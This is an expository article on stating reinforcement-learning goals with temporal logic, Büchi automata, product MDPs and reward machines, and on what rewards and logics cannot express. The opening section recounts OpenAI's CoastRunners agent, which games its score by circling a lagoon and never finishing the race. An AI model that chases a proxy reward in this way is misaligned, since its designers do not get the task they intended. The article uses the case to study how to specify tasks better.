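# Task requirements that scalar rewards cannot state directly: eventual termination, repeated visits, and how to combine them with reward

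## Requirements on whole runs, and a boat that never finished its race

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The designer supplies the reward, usually as a number after each step, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether programs and machines behave correctly, instead uses goals that are either true or false of a whole execution, such as "the program eventually terminates". Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to train agents on goals of this kind. This is difficult because ordinary learning algorithms need rewards, and some true-or-false goals cannot be translated into rewards without loss.

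An agent can score highly without completing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its passes to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher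 than that of human players, and higher than anyone can reach by completing the course in the normal way.

The agent learned to do very well at what the reward measured. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward given on the way to a goal, which changed the best behaviour. That description fits a little loosely, since OpenAI mentions no reward for finishing that the targets could have supplemented. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) instead write that the designers assumed the agent would try to finish, but nothing in the reward gave it a reason to. Their remedy, the omega-regular reward machine, makes "the agent eventually terminates the race" a condition that takes priority over any reward.

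"Collect a high score" and "eventually finish" differ in form as well as in content. A score is a sum, so hitting enough targets can make up for almost anything else that lowers it. Finishing is a yes-or-no property of the whole race, so a boat that never finishes fails that requirement however many targets it hits.

### A model of the boat

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

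$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P), \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') = 1,$$

where $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ a finite set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state, and $P(s,a,s')$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here.

A toy version of the race, with invented numbers, has three states: *lagoon*, where the boat starts, *channel* and *line*. The race has endless laps, so the boat can cross the line infinitely often. In the lagoon the agent can *circle*, which keeps it there and earns 3, or *leave* for the channel, which earns 0. In the channel its only action is to *race*, which earns 2 and carries the boat over the line with probability 0.8; with probability 0.2 the current sweeps it back into the lagoon. From the line its only action is to *continue* into the channel, which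 earns 0.

A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions that results:

$$\zeta = s_0\,a_0\,s_1\,a_1\,s_2 \ldots$$

One run begins with the sequence lagoon, leave, channel, race, line, continue, channel. Runs are infinite by convention, so if an execution stops, the usual approach is to repeat its final state forever.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history:

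$$\pi : (S \times A)^* \times S \to \mathcal{D}(A),$$

which says that $\pi$ takes any finite beginning of a run and returns a probability distribution over actions. If only the latest state matters, the policy is *positional*. Once the policy is fixed, every finite beginning of a run has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under the policy that always leaves the lagoon, the beginning lagoon, leave, channel, race, line has probability 0.8.

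The policy *Circle* stays in the lagoon forever, and *Race* always leaves it. *Lap first* leaves the lagoon if the boat has not yet crossed the line, and circles there if it has. Lap first is not positional, because its action in the lagoon depends on whether the boat has already crossed the line.

### Two ways of adding up reward

An infinite run can collect infinitely much reward, so researchers need some way to get a finite number out of it. The most common is discounted reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

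$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value under the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling earns a discounted return of $3 + 0.9 \cdot 3 + 0.81 \cdot 3 + \ldots = 30$, while always racing earns about 9.5, so the toy agent circles, as the real one did.

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for crossing the line. In the toy race a bonus of 6 is enough, because it makes racing worth about 32. If a stronger current lowered the boat's probability of getting across from 0.8 to 0.1, the same bonus would make racing worth only about 12, and the designer would need a bonus above 43. In reinforcement learning the probabilities are normally unknown, so the designer has to choose the bonus without knowing how large it must be. Alur and colleagues proved that for the task "eventually reach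 a target", no discounted reward chosen in advance is right for all transition probabilities.

Average reward, also called limit-average reward or mean payoff, takes the long-run mean per step:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})\Big].$$

The definition uses the lower limit because the running average may oscillate without converging. Circling has average reward 3. Racing has average reward 1, since the boat is in the channel at every second step and earns 2 there. Rewards from any finite stretch at the start of a run don't affect the average. Under lap first, the boat crosses the line, is eventually swept back into the lagoon, and circles from then on. Lap first therefore has the same average reward as circling, even though circling never finishes a lap.

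### Reward machines

So far the reward has depended only on the latest step, but many tasks, including very simple ones, need a reward that also depends on earlier steps. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot on a 12-by-9 office grid that earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The robot's position alone cannot determine the reward, because stepping into the office earns it only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine.

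A reward machine supplies the missing history. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite-state machine whose inputs are the high-level events that the agent detects and whose outputs are rewards. If $\sigma_t$ is the set of events at step $t$, then

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t)(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $u_t$ is the machine's current state, $\delta_u$ moves it on, and $\delta_r$ picks the reward function that applies in that state. The coffee task needs two working states. In $u_0$, before the coffee, every reward is 0, and reaching the coffee machine leads to $u_1$. In $u_1$, reaching the office yields a reward of 1 and ends the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues also place decorations on the floor, and stepping on one ends the task with nothing. In the run that Parac and colleagues trace, the robot starts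 one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps onto it, steps back and walks two cells down to the office. The machine stays in $u_0$ for the start, moves to $u_1$ at the coffee, remains there for two steps and finishes at the office.

The agent then chooses actions based on the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state. With these pairs as states, the reward depends only on the latest step, as it did in the boat race, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning (which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state) apply again. A reward machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that no reward machine can base rewards on an unbounded count of visits to a state, because its memory is finite.

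A reward machine still outputs numbers, which the agent then discounts or averages. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls it a procedural description of how to reward the agent, and contrasts it with temporal logic, which specifies what should happen.

### Requirements that a run satisfies or violates

To declare what should happen, start with a few propositions that are true or false in each state. A labelling function $L$ assigns to every state the set of propositions true there. In the toy race, let "line" be true at the line and "lagoon" in the lagoon. A run then yields an infinite sequence of labels, and a qualitative requirement is simply a set $\mathcal{L}$ of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. The value of a policy is the probability that its run is acceptable:

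$$J(\pi) = \Pr_\pi\big(L(\zeta) \in \mathcal{L}\big).$$

Writing infinite sets down takes a language, and the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. Its formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or" and a handful of temporal operators. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") says that $\varphi$ holds at the next step. $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ ("until") says that $\varphi$ holds at some point and $\psi$ holds at every step before it. The remaining two are abbreviations:

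$$\mathsf{F}\varphi = \text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi, \qquad \mathsf{G}\varphi = \neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi.$$

$\mathsf{F}$ reads "eventually" and $\mathsf{G}$ "always": $\varphi$ always holds if its negation never does.

Familiar control problems have very short formulas in this notation. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole on a cart as $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, driving an underpowered car up a hill as $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{up}$. The car's task is an instance of *reachability*, which requires some step of the run to satisfy the target. The pole's task is an instance of *safety*, which requires that no step be bad.

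The formula $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ means that at every point of the run a $b$ still lies ahead, so $b$ happens infinitely often. $\mathsf{FG}\,b$ means "eventually always", that is, from some point on $b$ holds at every step. A run in which $b$ is true only at every second step satisfies $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ but violates $\mathsf{FG}\,b$. The negation of $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ is $\mathsf{FG}\,\neg b$, because $b$ happens only finitely often exactly when, from some point on, it never happens.

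With these in hand, the three policies for the boat compare as follows. The last four columns give the probability of satisfying each requirement.

| Policy | Discounted reward ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Average reward | F line | GF line | FG lagoon | G lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lap first | 16.8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Race | 9.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Discounted reward ranks the policies in the reverse of the order that anyone who wants laps would choose. This reversal follows from the numbers in the toy race and need not happen in general. But neither reward column accounts for crossing the line, so whether the agent crosses it depends on where the targets happen to be.

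### Safety and liveness

Requirements also differ in what a finite piece of a run can settle. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. Take a property $P$ to be a set of infinite sequences. It is a *safety* property if every sequence that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing helps:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_{i}\beta \notin P,$$

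where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. It is a *liveness* property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

with $\alpha$ ranging over finite beginnings.

$\mathsf{G}\,\textit{lagoon}$ is a safety property, which the boat violates as soon as it enters the channel. $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ is a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider give termination as an example of one. We need to know the circling boat's policy to tell whether it will eventually finish. A recording of it circling, however long, cannot show that it never will, because the boat might leave the lagoon one step after the recording stops.

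$\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{line}$ and $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{lagoon}$ are also liveness properties, but they are harder to observe than $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$. One crossing proves that the boat eventually crosses, but no finite number of crossings proves that it will cross infinitely often. The definition of liveness allows this because the "good thing" it requires need not be a single event. In Alpern and Schneider's example of starvation freedom, a process must make progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an infinite collection of events.

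The continuation $\beta$ ranges over all sequences of states, including those that a given MDP cannot produce. If the boat could sink, no run of that MDP would reach the line afterwards. Eventually reaching the line would still be a liveness property, because $\beta$ can be a sequence in which the sunken boat reaches it.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Stay afloat until you cross the line" requires that the boat not sink before crossing, which is safety, and that it eventually cross, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way into a safety part and a liveness part. Let $\bar P$ contain every sequence whose finite beginnings can all be extended into $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain every sequence except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The sequences in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are then exactly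 those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended into it. If a beginning can be extended into $P$, that extension lies in $L$. If it cannot, none of its extensions lies in $\bar P$, so all of them lie in $L$.

### An automaton for "infinitely often"

A learning algorithm cannot work with an infinite set directly, and it cannot wait for the end of an infinite run to find out whether a formula held. It needs something that moves along with the run. A Büchi automaton does this job. It is a finite automaton with states $Q$, a start state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ and a set of accepting states, and it takes in one label per step. It accepts an infinite sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often:

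$$\inf(\rho) \cap \textit{Acc} \neq \emptyset,$$

where $\rho$ is the sequence of automaton states and $\inf(\rho)$ the set of those that recur forever.

Two states are enough for $\mathsf{GF}\,b$. The start state, $q_0$, means "the last label did not contain $b$", and the accepting state, $q_1$, means "the last label contained $b$". From either state, a label containing $b$ leads to $q_1$ and any other label leads to $q_0$. If $b$ occurs at every second step, the automaton alternates between the two states forever and accepts. If $b$ occurs at the first thousand steps and never again, the automaton stays in $q_1$ for a thousand steps and then in $q_0$ forever, so it rejects.

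Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, put the acceptance mark on states, as here, while Hahn and colleagues put it on transitions. With accepting transitions, an automaton for $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ needs only one state, with an accepting loop for $b$ and an ordinary loop for "not $b$". Büchi automata can recognise the same properties under either convention.

Alpern and Schneider also give a test for liveness that can be applied to the drawing. A deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each state has at most one transition for each label, specifies a liveness property if every state has a transition for every possible label and a path to some accepting state. Both states in the drawing meet these conditions.

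The properties that Büchi automata recognise are called *omega-regular*. They include everything that LTL can express, and algorithms can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, though the automaton may have to be nondeterministic. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises $\mathsf{FG}\,b$, which requires $b$ to hold forever from some moment on. Accepting a run then depends on guessing that moment, and in a learning setting the agent usually has to make the guess.

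### Running the automaton beside the boat

The *product MDP* joins environment and automaton into one model. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$, its actions are those of the MDP, and for a deterministic automaton its probabilities are

$$P^\times\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows by taking in the label of the state just entered.

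For the boat, let $b$ stand for "line". Three environment states and two automaton states make six pairs. The start is $(\text{lagoon}, q_0)$, because the lagoon carries no $b$. Circling leads back to the same pair. Leaving leads to $(\text{channel}, q_0)$, again without a $b$. Racing from there has two outcomes: with probability 0.8 the boat enters the line, the automaton takes in $b$, and the new pair is $(\text{line}, q_1)$; with probability 0.2 the pair is $(\text{lagoon}, q_0)$ once more. From $(\text{line}, q_1)$ the boat continues into the channel, the automaton finds no $b$, and the pair is $(\text{channel}, q_0)$. That completes the construction:

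| From | Action | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (lagoon, $q_0$) | circle | (lagoon, $q_0$) | 1 |
| (lagoon, $q_0$) | leave | (channel, $q_0$) | 1 |
| (channel, $q_0$) | race | (line, $q_1$) | 0.8 |
| (channel, $q_0$) | race | (lagoon, $q_0$) | 0.2 |
| (line, $q_1$) | continue | (channel, $q_0$) | 1 |

Only three of the six pairs occur, and $(\text{line}, q_1)$ is the accepting one. The requirement "cross the line infinitely often" is now "visit this pair infinitely often", which is a statement about states of an ordinary MDP.

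Whether a policy does that depends on where its run settles. An *end component* is a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and reach every state from every other. In a finite MDP, with probability 1, a run eventually stays inside some end component and uses all of its states and actions infinitely often. The circling policy settles in the end component made up of the pair $(\text{lagoon}, q_0)$ and the action circle, which contains no accepting pair. The racing policy settles in the one made up of all three pairs and the actions leave, race and continue, which contains $(\text{line}, q_1)$.

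In this example the automaton state adds no information beyond the boat's position. It does add information for $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$, whose automaton is the same except that it stays in $q_1$ once it gets there, whatever the label. Five pairs can then occur, and two of them contain the lagoon: $(\text{lagoon}, q_0)$ before any crossing and $(\text{lagoon}, q_1)$ after one. The lap-first policy, which depended on the history in the original MDP, is positional in the product, since it leaves the lagoon in the first pair and circles in the second. More generally, Shao proves that a positional policy that maximizes the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product gives an optimal policy for the LTL formula in the original MDP, with the automaton state as its only memory.

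The product also works for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. The agent takes a step in the real environment, observes the label and looks up the automaton's next state in $\delta$. Alur and colleagues give the product with a reward machine, which is built the same way, as a simple example of a construction that needs only a simulator of the environment, not $P$ itself.

### The word "qualitative"

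Researchers usually call requirements such as $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ qualitative and rewards quantitative. Hahn and colleagues use both words but warn that they "can be misleading". A single run either meets such a requirement or does not, but when chance affects the outcome, a policy can produce many different runs, and the agent maximises the probability of meeting the requirement. Suppose that racing in the channel takes the boat over the line with probability 0.7, back to the lagoon with probability 0.2, and permanently onto the rocks with probability 0.1. The best chance of ever crossing the line is then $0.7/(0.7+0.1) = 0.875$, and choosing between policies means comparing such probabilities. Rewards can also be used to state yes-or-no conditions. "Earn a discounted reward above 25" is such a condition on a policy, and in the original toy race circling meets it while racing does not.

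The same paper also uses the word in a narrower sense for known MDPs. Qualitative model checking finds the states from which the agent can satisfy the requirement with probability exactly 1, and quantitative model checking computes the best achievable probability for the remaining states. In a finite MDP, the qualitative result depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If the toy boat had a 1% chance of getting through the channel on each attempt, and the current otherwise swept it back to the lagoon, it would still cross the line infinitely often with probability 1 under the racing policy.

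## What temporal logic can and cannot say about a task

"The boat eventually finishes" is one of the shortest formulas in LTL: $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{finish}$, or $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ in the toy race. Termination is also a standard use of temporal logic. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, writes the total correctness of a program roughly as

$$(\textit{at start} \wedge \varphi) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}(\textit{at end} \wedge \psi),$$

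which requires a program that starts with an input satisfying $\varphi$ to reach its end at some point, with an output satisfying $\psi$.

Hahn and colleagues write that the boat requirement "cannot be expressed directly as a reward machine or in formal logic". The part about logic would be false if the requirement were termination alone, which they call an omega-regular objective one sentence earlier. The claim makes sense if it refers to the whole objective they describe there: to collect as much discounted reward as possible, provided that the boat eventually finishes. LTL can express "eventually" but cannot assign points, while a reward machine can assign points but, given the result of Alur and colleagues, cannot reliably enforce "eventually".

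### Two groups of runs, and no ranking inside them

A run either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so the formula can rank policies only by their probability of satisfying it. Suppose a second policy circles in the lagoon ten times and then follows the lap-first policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lap-first policy earns 16.8 and the second policy earns 25.4. Both cross the line with probability 1, so $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ gives them the same value.

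A designer can move some of the score into the formula. If *hit* is true whenever the boat hits a target, then "hit at least three targets and then finish" is

$$\mathsf{F}(\textit{hit} \wedge \mathsf{XF}(\textit{hit} \wedge \mathsf{XF}(\textit{hit} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}))).$$

The same construction works for any fixed number of targets. But a run with three hits and a run with three hundred both satisfy this formula, and no fixed number expresses "as many as possible". Whether a policy hits as many targets as possible depends on what other policies can achieve in the same environment, so a single run is not enough to determine it.

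Hahn and colleagues also give a milder example, in which a robot has to bring mail and coffee to an office. It may fetch them in either order, but preferably the mail first, so that the coffee doesn't get cold. A single formula can allow both orders or forbid one of them, but it cannot allow both and prefer one. Adding a second formula with lower priority (a lexicographic objective) would be enough here, because the preference has only two levels, whereas a score can have any number.

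### Reachability in first-order logic

Logics whose formulas are either true or false do not provide a score. Other limits depend on the logic. First-order logic, for example, cannot always define even reachability.

First-order logic has "for all" and "there is", with variables that stand for individual objects. Let the objects be the states of a system, let $R(x,y)$ mean that one step can lead from $x$ to $y$, and let $T(x)$ mean that $x$ is a target. Then "a target is reachable from $x$ in exactly two steps" is

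$$\exists y\,\exists z\;\big(R(x,y) \wedge R(y,z) \wedge T(z)\big),$$

and there is a similar formula for every fixed number of steps. "Reachable in some number of steps" would join infinitely many of these with "or", and a formula has to be finite.

That alone doesn't rule out another finite formula. Otto (2026), in *Invariance and Expressiveness*, rules it out with the compactness theorem, which states that if every finite part of a set of first-order formulas can be true together, the whole set can be. If some formula $\varphi$ defined reachability, we could put it in a set with the formulas "no target is reachable in exactly $n$ steps", one for each $n$. Any finite part of this set can be true, because we can place the target at the end of a corridor longer than every $n$ in that part. By compactness, some system makes the whole set true. In that system a target is reachable, but not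 in any finite number of steps, which is a contradiction.

No first-order formula defines reachability, even if we consider only finite systems, such as the MDPs in this subject. The compactness theorem cannot be used to show this because it fails when only finite systems are allowed. *Arithmetic, First-Order Logic, and Counting Quantifiers* proves that reachability on finite graphs remains undefinable even after adding arithmetic addition and quantifiers that count.

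Wolper cites a theorem from Hans Kamp's 1968 thesis, by which temporal logic with "until" has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over a linear order. In the first-order version, variables stand for moments of a run, and the basic relation is "earlier than", which can hold between moments any number of steps apart. For example, $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ becomes $\exists t\;\textit{line}(t)$. Deciding whether some run satisfies an LTL formula takes an amount of memory polynomial in the formula's length, but for first-order formulas the memory needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

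### Every second step

People called temporal logic "expressively complete" because of Kamp's theorem. Wolper thought this a poor name, at least for computer science, and gave a simple property that LTL cannot express: $p$ holds at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may or may not hold at odd steps. For example, a program might have to check some condition at every second step but be free to check it at other steps too.

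The obvious attempt is

$$p \wedge \mathsf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\neg p) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\neg p \rightarrow \mathsf{X}p),$$

but this forces $p$ to alternate. It rejects the run in which $p$ always holds, and that run meets the requirement.

Wolper proves that no temporal logic formula expresses the requirement that $p$ hold at every even step. He uses runs of the form $p^i(\neg p)p^\omega$, in which $p$ holds for the first $i$ steps, fails once, and holds forever after. He shows by induction that a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these runs with $i > n$. Each "next" moves the point of evaluation one step closer to the gap where $p$ fails, so $n$ of them cannot reach a gap more than $n$ steps away. "Until" can cover any distance, but its subformulas have the same truth value at every step more than $n$ steps before the gap, so its own truth value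 there does not depend on whether the number of those steps is odd or even. If steps are numbered from 0 and $i$ is an even number greater than $n$, the gap falls on an even step and the run violates the requirement, while the run with $i+1$ in place of $i$ has its gap on an odd step and satisfies it. The formula has the same truth value on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them.

A Büchi automaton needs only two states for this, *even* and *odd*. Both are accepting, and the automaton alternates between them. From *odd* it can move on any label, but from *even* it can move only on a label that contains $p$. If $p$ is missing at an even step, the automaton has no move and rejects.

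So LTL covers only part of the omega-regular properties, and the part has an exact description. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) characterises it by the absence of counting. For a property $L$ that LTL can express, there is a number $n$ such that

$$u v^n w \in L \iff u v^{n+m} w \in L \quad \text{for all } m,$$

whatever the finite pieces $u$ and $v$ and the infinite remainder $w$. A similar condition applies to pieces that repeat inside an infinite loop. Once a piece has occurred $n$ times in a row, further repetitions make no difference. "Every even step" breaks this rule, since one more $p$ before the gap changes the verdict. The paper also proves that LTL can express every omega-regular property that is positional, meaning roughly that a player who can win a game with that property as the goal can do so without memory. An omega-regular requirement beyond LTL therefore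 needs memory in at least one game.

Wolper considers several repairs. One is to let formulas introduce a hidden proposition $q$ that alternates, and then require $\mathsf{G}(q \rightarrow p)$, but this makes satisfiability as hard to decide as for first-order logic. His own extension adds operators built from simple grammars, and its satisfiability is no harder to decide than that of LTL. *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (2016) lists other extensions, all exactly as expressive as Büchi automata. Someone who controls the labels of an MDP can more simply add a label *even* that flips at every step, and then state the requirement in plain LTL as $\mathsf{G}(\textit{even} \rightarrow p)$.

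### Comparing counts

Moving from LTL to automata removes the problem with even steps, but an automaton still has finitely many states. It therefore cannot recognise some yes-or-no properties of a run, such as "by the time it finishes, the boat has hit more targets than other boats".

To see why, suppose that a deterministic automaton with $k$ states did. Let the boat begin by hitting 0, 1, 2, … or $k$ targets. There are $k+1$ such beginnings and only $k$ states, so two different numbers of hits, $i < j$, lead to the same state. Now let the boat hit $i$ other boats and finish. The run with $i$ targets violates the requirement and the run with $j$ targets satisfies it, but the automaton either accepts both or rejects both, because it was in the same state when the two runs began to match. For a nondeterministic automaton, the same argument works with sets of states.

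A plain sum of rewards can express the requirement that targets outnumber collisions. If each target adds 1 point and each collision subtracts 1, the total is positive exactly when the requirement is met. The running total is a counter with no upper limit, which neither an automaton nor a reward machine's finite memory can provide.

A common LTL formula has the same limitation. In his lecture slides on temporal logic, Mike Gordon writes "every request is followed by an acknowledgement" as $\mathsf{G}(\textit{Req} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{Ack})$ and notes that the numbers of requests and acknowledgements may differ. For example, one acknowledgement after ten requests satisfies the formula. An LTL formula can require ten acknowledgements, or any other fixed number, but it cannot require as many acknowledgements as requests when the number of requests has no upper limit.

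The limit also applies to some requirements that don't mention numbers. Let "$p$ holds at regular intervals" mean that, for some $k$, $p$ holds at every $k$-th step. This is omega-regular for any fixed $k$, but the *Short Note* proves that it is not when $k$ is left open. An automaton for the open version would have to accept the run that repeats $p$ followed by $m$ steps without $p$, even if $m$ exceeds its number of states. It must then pass through some state twice inside each gap. Repeating the loop between those two visits lengthens the gap, and the automaton still accepts. It therefore also accepts a run in which each gap is longer than the one before, although $p$ does not hold at regular intervals in that run.

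Adding memory to a temporal logic lets it express more properties but can make it harder to analyze. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) attaches formal languages to the temporal operators and obtains a strict hierarchy. LTL is at the bottom, LTL with regular languages comes next and remains omega-regular, and above it are versions with a stack, which can match $n$ occurrences of $a$ with $n$ of $b$. An algorithm can still decide whether a formula is satisfiable if the input alone determines when the stack grows and shrinks, but no algorithm can do so for arbitrary deterministic stack machines. Reinforcement learning has counterparts in counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines, which *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites.

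### What the agent could have done

"Always be able to return to the start" is a sensible instruction for a robot, but even a logic with unlimited counting could not express it as a property of runs. Suppose there is a gate between the toy boat's lagoon and the channel, open in one version of the environment and locked in the other, where the action *leave* keeps the boat in the lagoon. A boat that circles forever produces the same run in both versions, even though it could reach the line at any time if the gate were open and never if it were locked. Any set of acceptable runs either includes this run or excludes it, so it cannot accept the boat's behavior in one version and reject it in the other.

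Gordon gives a corresponding proof that LTL cannot express "the system can always reach a state where $P$ holds", and credits it to a textbook by Huth and Ryan. The proof compares two models. The first has a state $s_0$ where $P$ is false and a state $s_1$ where $P$ is true. From $s_0$ the system can stay or move to $s_1$, where it remains. The second has only $s_0$, with its loop. Every path of the second model is also a path of the first, so an LTL formula that holds on all paths of the first holds on all paths of the second. The property is true of the first model and false of the second, so no LTL formula expresses it.

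Branching-time logics can. In computation tree logic (CTL), each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over paths, $\mathsf{A}$ for "on all paths" or $\mathsf{E}$ for "on some path". The instruction becomes

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\textit{start},$$

that is, on all paths and at every step, some path leads from there to the start. As Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, points out, the nearest linear formula, $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{start}$ on all paths, is too strong, because it obliges the system to keep returning. CTL is no replacement for LTL, however. Kfoury (2018), in *Model-Checking*, notes that it has no equivalent of $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ and cannot express fairness. The logic CTL\*, which Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, define, allows a path quantifier in front of any linear-time formula and so covers both.

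With a learning agent, whether $\mathsf{EF}\,\textit{line}$ is true depends on which paths count. If only the circling policy's paths count, the formula is false even with the gate open, because that policy never leaves. "Able" has to refer to what the environment permits, regardless of what the agent does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, build this into a definition. They call a task *modal* if it evaluates the agent partly on what was possible along its run. An ordinary Markovian reward depends on the current step. A modal reward function also takes the transition function as an argument:

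$$R^{\Diamond} : S \times A \times \big(S \times A \to \Delta(S)\big) \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. One of their examples gives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for ever entering a state from which the agent cannot reach the initial state.

The theorem concerns how a reward orders all policies from worst to best. For any modal reward and any one transition function $\tau$, some ordinary reward gives the same ordering. But no single ordinary reward does so for every $\tau$ unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on $\tau$ never affects the ordering.

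The first part holds because substituting the known $\tau$ into $R^{\Diamond}$ gives an ordinary reward. The second follows almost immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so its importance depends on whether natural tasks are non-vacuous. A small example shows that they can be. Suppose that the boat may enter a side basin, which has an exit in one environment and none in another. Entering for the first time earns 2, but the boat loses 3 if it can then no longer get back to the lagoon. Entering and remaining inside forever therefore earns 2 if there is an exit and −1 if there is not, while staying out earns 0, so the better policy depends on the environment. Yet each policy produces the same run in both environments, so an ordinary reward gives it the same return in both and must rank the two policies the same way.

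In this example, any score that an algorithm computes from the run alone fails in the same way, whether or not it is Markovian. This includes the output of a reward machine, so adding an automaton's memory to the state doesn't help.

Skalse and Abate argue that to use the first part of the theorem, a designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable, which takes the kind of detailed model that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. An agent works in one environment at a time, so I think the first part could be enough for a designer who has such a model, as they often do for a simulator. Even then, the list may be wrong after deployment, which Skalse and Abate see as a reason to want modal tasks. An agent that avoids states from which it could quickly get into danger has some margin if the simulator underestimated the risk.

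Such tasks may well be learnable. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns the value of side tasks, such as returning to the start, from the same experience it uses to learn its main task, without carrying the side tasks out. The main reward then depends on these estimates. For the return instruction, they multiply the reward for a step by $\tanh(V^\star(s'))$, where $V^\star(s')$ is the best achievable value of returning from the next state, so a step to a state from which the agent cannot return earns nothing. They expect the method to converge in small environments but have not proved this or tested the method. They also suggest basing rewards on a probabilistic version of CTL, whose formulas can require, for example, that the chance of getting back be at least 0.9.

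### Logics that return numbers

True-or-false formulas don't give a score, but a formula can be made to return a number instead. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) does this with a version of LTL on finite runs. Propositions take values between 0 and 1, "not" turns $x$ into $1-x$, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually" takes the maximum over the run and "always" the minimum. A monitor computes the formula's value as the run unfolds and gives it to the agent as reward, so the agent gets feedback before it has completed the task. In the paper's experiments, these monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments.

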